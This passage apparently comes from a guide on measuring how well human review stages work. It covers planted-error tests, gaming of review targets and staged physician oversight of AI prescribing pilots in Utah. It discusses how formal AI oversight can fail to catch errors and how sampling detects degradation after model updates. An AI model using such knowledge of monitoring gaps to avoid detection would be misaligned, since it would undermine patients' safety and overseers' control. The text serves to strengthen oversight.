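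All these figures become less informative when managers turn them into targets. Reviewers who must spend two minutes on each case can do something else while it is on the screen, and reviewers who must comment can write "checked". Some targets also do harm. If an official at the benefits office had to spend seven minutes on each case instead of six, they could handle only 8.6 cases an hour while nine arrived, and the backlog would keep growing. A target override rate could push reviewers to overturn good decisions. Planted errors are harder to cheat on because the reviewer has to find them, but a manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate has a reason to plant easy ones.

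Reviewers may also object that such measurement is surveillance. A log of every click and pause can reveal who takes breaks or works slowly because of an illness. Reviewers who fear that unusual numbers will count against them may start to copy their colleagues' decisions, so monitoring could reduce the independence it is meant to protect.

These objections are good reasons to limit measurement, but not to avoid it. In one set of experiments, people working with a partner tried as hard as people working alone only when they expected feedback on their own results. Without measurements, managers may also blame errors caused by an impossible workload on the last person who signed.

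One compromise is to keep detailed records for a random sample of cases, show individual results only to the reviewer concerned, and give managers figures for the whole stage. Managers rarely need names to decide about workloads, screen design or the order of stages. An airport may still have to reassign a screener who repeatedly misses weapons, but it can tell staff in advance what would lead to reassignment.

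### Adding, moving, merging or removing a stage

Before changing an approval chain, an organisation should measure what each stage adds to the others, because a reviewer who does well alone may add little to the chain. Suppose the benefits office plants 100 errors at the start of a two-stage chain. The first official catches 70, and the second catches six of the remaining 30. But when the second official receives 100 similar cases that the first official hasn't signed, they catch the error in 65. The second official is competent, and would have caught about 20 of the 30 if the two officials' misses were independent.

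The office could then hide the first signature and repeat the test. If the second official catches about 20 of the errors that the first one misses, seeing the signature was the problem, and the office can fix it by keeping the signature hidden. If the number stays near six, the two officials probably overlook the same kinds of error, and one of them should check something else, such as the original payslips.

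The next table shows what evidence would support each kind of change, and what could go wrong afterwards.

| Change | Evidence that supports it | What to watch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add a stage | The new reviewer finds planted errors that the others miss, and the window leaves time for another review | Earlier reviewers may become less careful, and corrections may come too late |
| Move a stage earlier | Reviewers find errors but correct them too late, and the evidence they need exists sooner | Reviewers may miss errors that arise after the check |
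| Merge two stages | Both reviewers catch mostly the same errors | The combined stage may lack one reviewer's special knowledge |
| Remove a stage | It stops few errors that the others miss, or does more harm by blocking good decisions | Staff may submit worse proposals once nobody deters them |

Organisations find it easier to add a stage than to remove one, partly because managers who remove a stage may have to answer for the next error. They could set each new stage to end on a fixed date unless the evidence supports keeping it. They could also remove a stage for a random tenth of cases before removing it altogether.

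An approval stage that has caught nothing for a year may still be worth keeping if it guards against a rare disaster. A year of ordinary records cannot show whether it does, but the organisation can plant errors to test whether reviewers would recognise such a disaster in time. If they would not, the organisation has a reason to redesign the stage, even if it cannot safely remove it.

Measurements also go out of date. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* advises company boards to treat major model updates, changes of provider and new links to other software as events that may reopen an approval. A company might introduce a program to summarise documents and later use it to rank them under the same approval. Erpenbach therefore recommends a "functional continuity review", which checks whether the system still has the role that the organisation approved. The organisation should also measure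 its reviewers' catch rate again after these events, because a new version may make mistakes that reviewers have not learned to recognise.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

A pilot programme in Utah shows how hard it is to decide when human review can be reduced. In autumn 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults in the state prescriptions for acne treatments selected by an AI system. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, limited to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. In the third stage, physicians review a sample each week.

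The system can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. This limits the harm a mistake can do, and is a better argument for reducing review than Nolla's main performance figure. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. As with any approval rate, its value as evidence depends on whether the clinicians had formed their own view first. Some agreement would also arise by chance. If one cream suited 80 per cent of patients, a program that always prescribed it would agree with a careful doctor 80 per cent of the time.

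Utah had already faced this problem in a pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. They then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement lists how often physicians agree with the system as a benchmark, but does not state a required rate.

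In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, but the state refused. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. This reasoning treats formal oversight as proof of functional oversight, but a physician's review makes a refill safer only if the physician would notice a mistake.

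The state has better evidence than the agreement rate. When a physician disagrees with Doctronic's system, a further review assesses how risky the disagreement was. This can show whether the system's errors are serious, but it does not cover errors the physician accepted. Planted errors, or a second physician's independent review of some approved cases, would provide evidence about those errors.

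The small number of patients also limits what the first stage of Nolla's pilot can show. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the physicians catch only 70 per cent of serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 4.2 per cent. After 500 patients without a serious error being found, these limits would fall to about 0.6 and 0.9 per cent. It therefore makes sense to examine the evidence after 100 patients, but reaching that number is not sufficient reason to reduce review.

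In the second stage, prescriptions go ahead by default instead of waiting for a physician. To justify this change, Nolla would need to show that physicians who choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice rarely find the system's choice unsafe, and that physicians catch planted errors, such as a recommended cream that contains something the patient is allergic to.

Nolla would also have to show that a correction the next day still helps. That requires knowing when patients first use the medicine and how quickly a physician can reach them. If most patients start the same evening, daily review can save them from weeks of the wrong treatment but not from an immediate allergic reaction. An automatic rule could prevent that harm by blocking prescriptions that conflict with a recorded allergy.

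During the second stage, the company could keep prior approval for a randomly chosen half of patients and compare how long each group waited and how often physicians changed the treatment. Each group would have at most a few hundred patients, too few to reliably compare rates of serious harm.

The move to weekly samples requires evidence that physicians would notice if the system got worse. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, physicians review 20 of them, and an update introduces an error into 1 per cent of prescriptions. A week's sample would have an 18 per cent chance of containing such an error. After five weeks the chance would be 63 per cent, and about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription. Physicians could find the fault sooner by reviewing more cases after each update and paying closer attention to unusual patients. They would still need a random sample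 to estimate the overall error rate.

Outside evaluators could help to set these requirements. Utah's new programme includes them, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The state's contract with Nolla allows state-approved auditors to receive data for statistical validation (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

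The contract also requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol. This prevents the company from loosening its own oversight, but it could delay a return to stricter review. The parties can avoid that delay by agreeing in advance when stricter review must resume. For example, a serious error or a major update to the system could automatically restore prior approval until physicians have reviewed another 100 patients.
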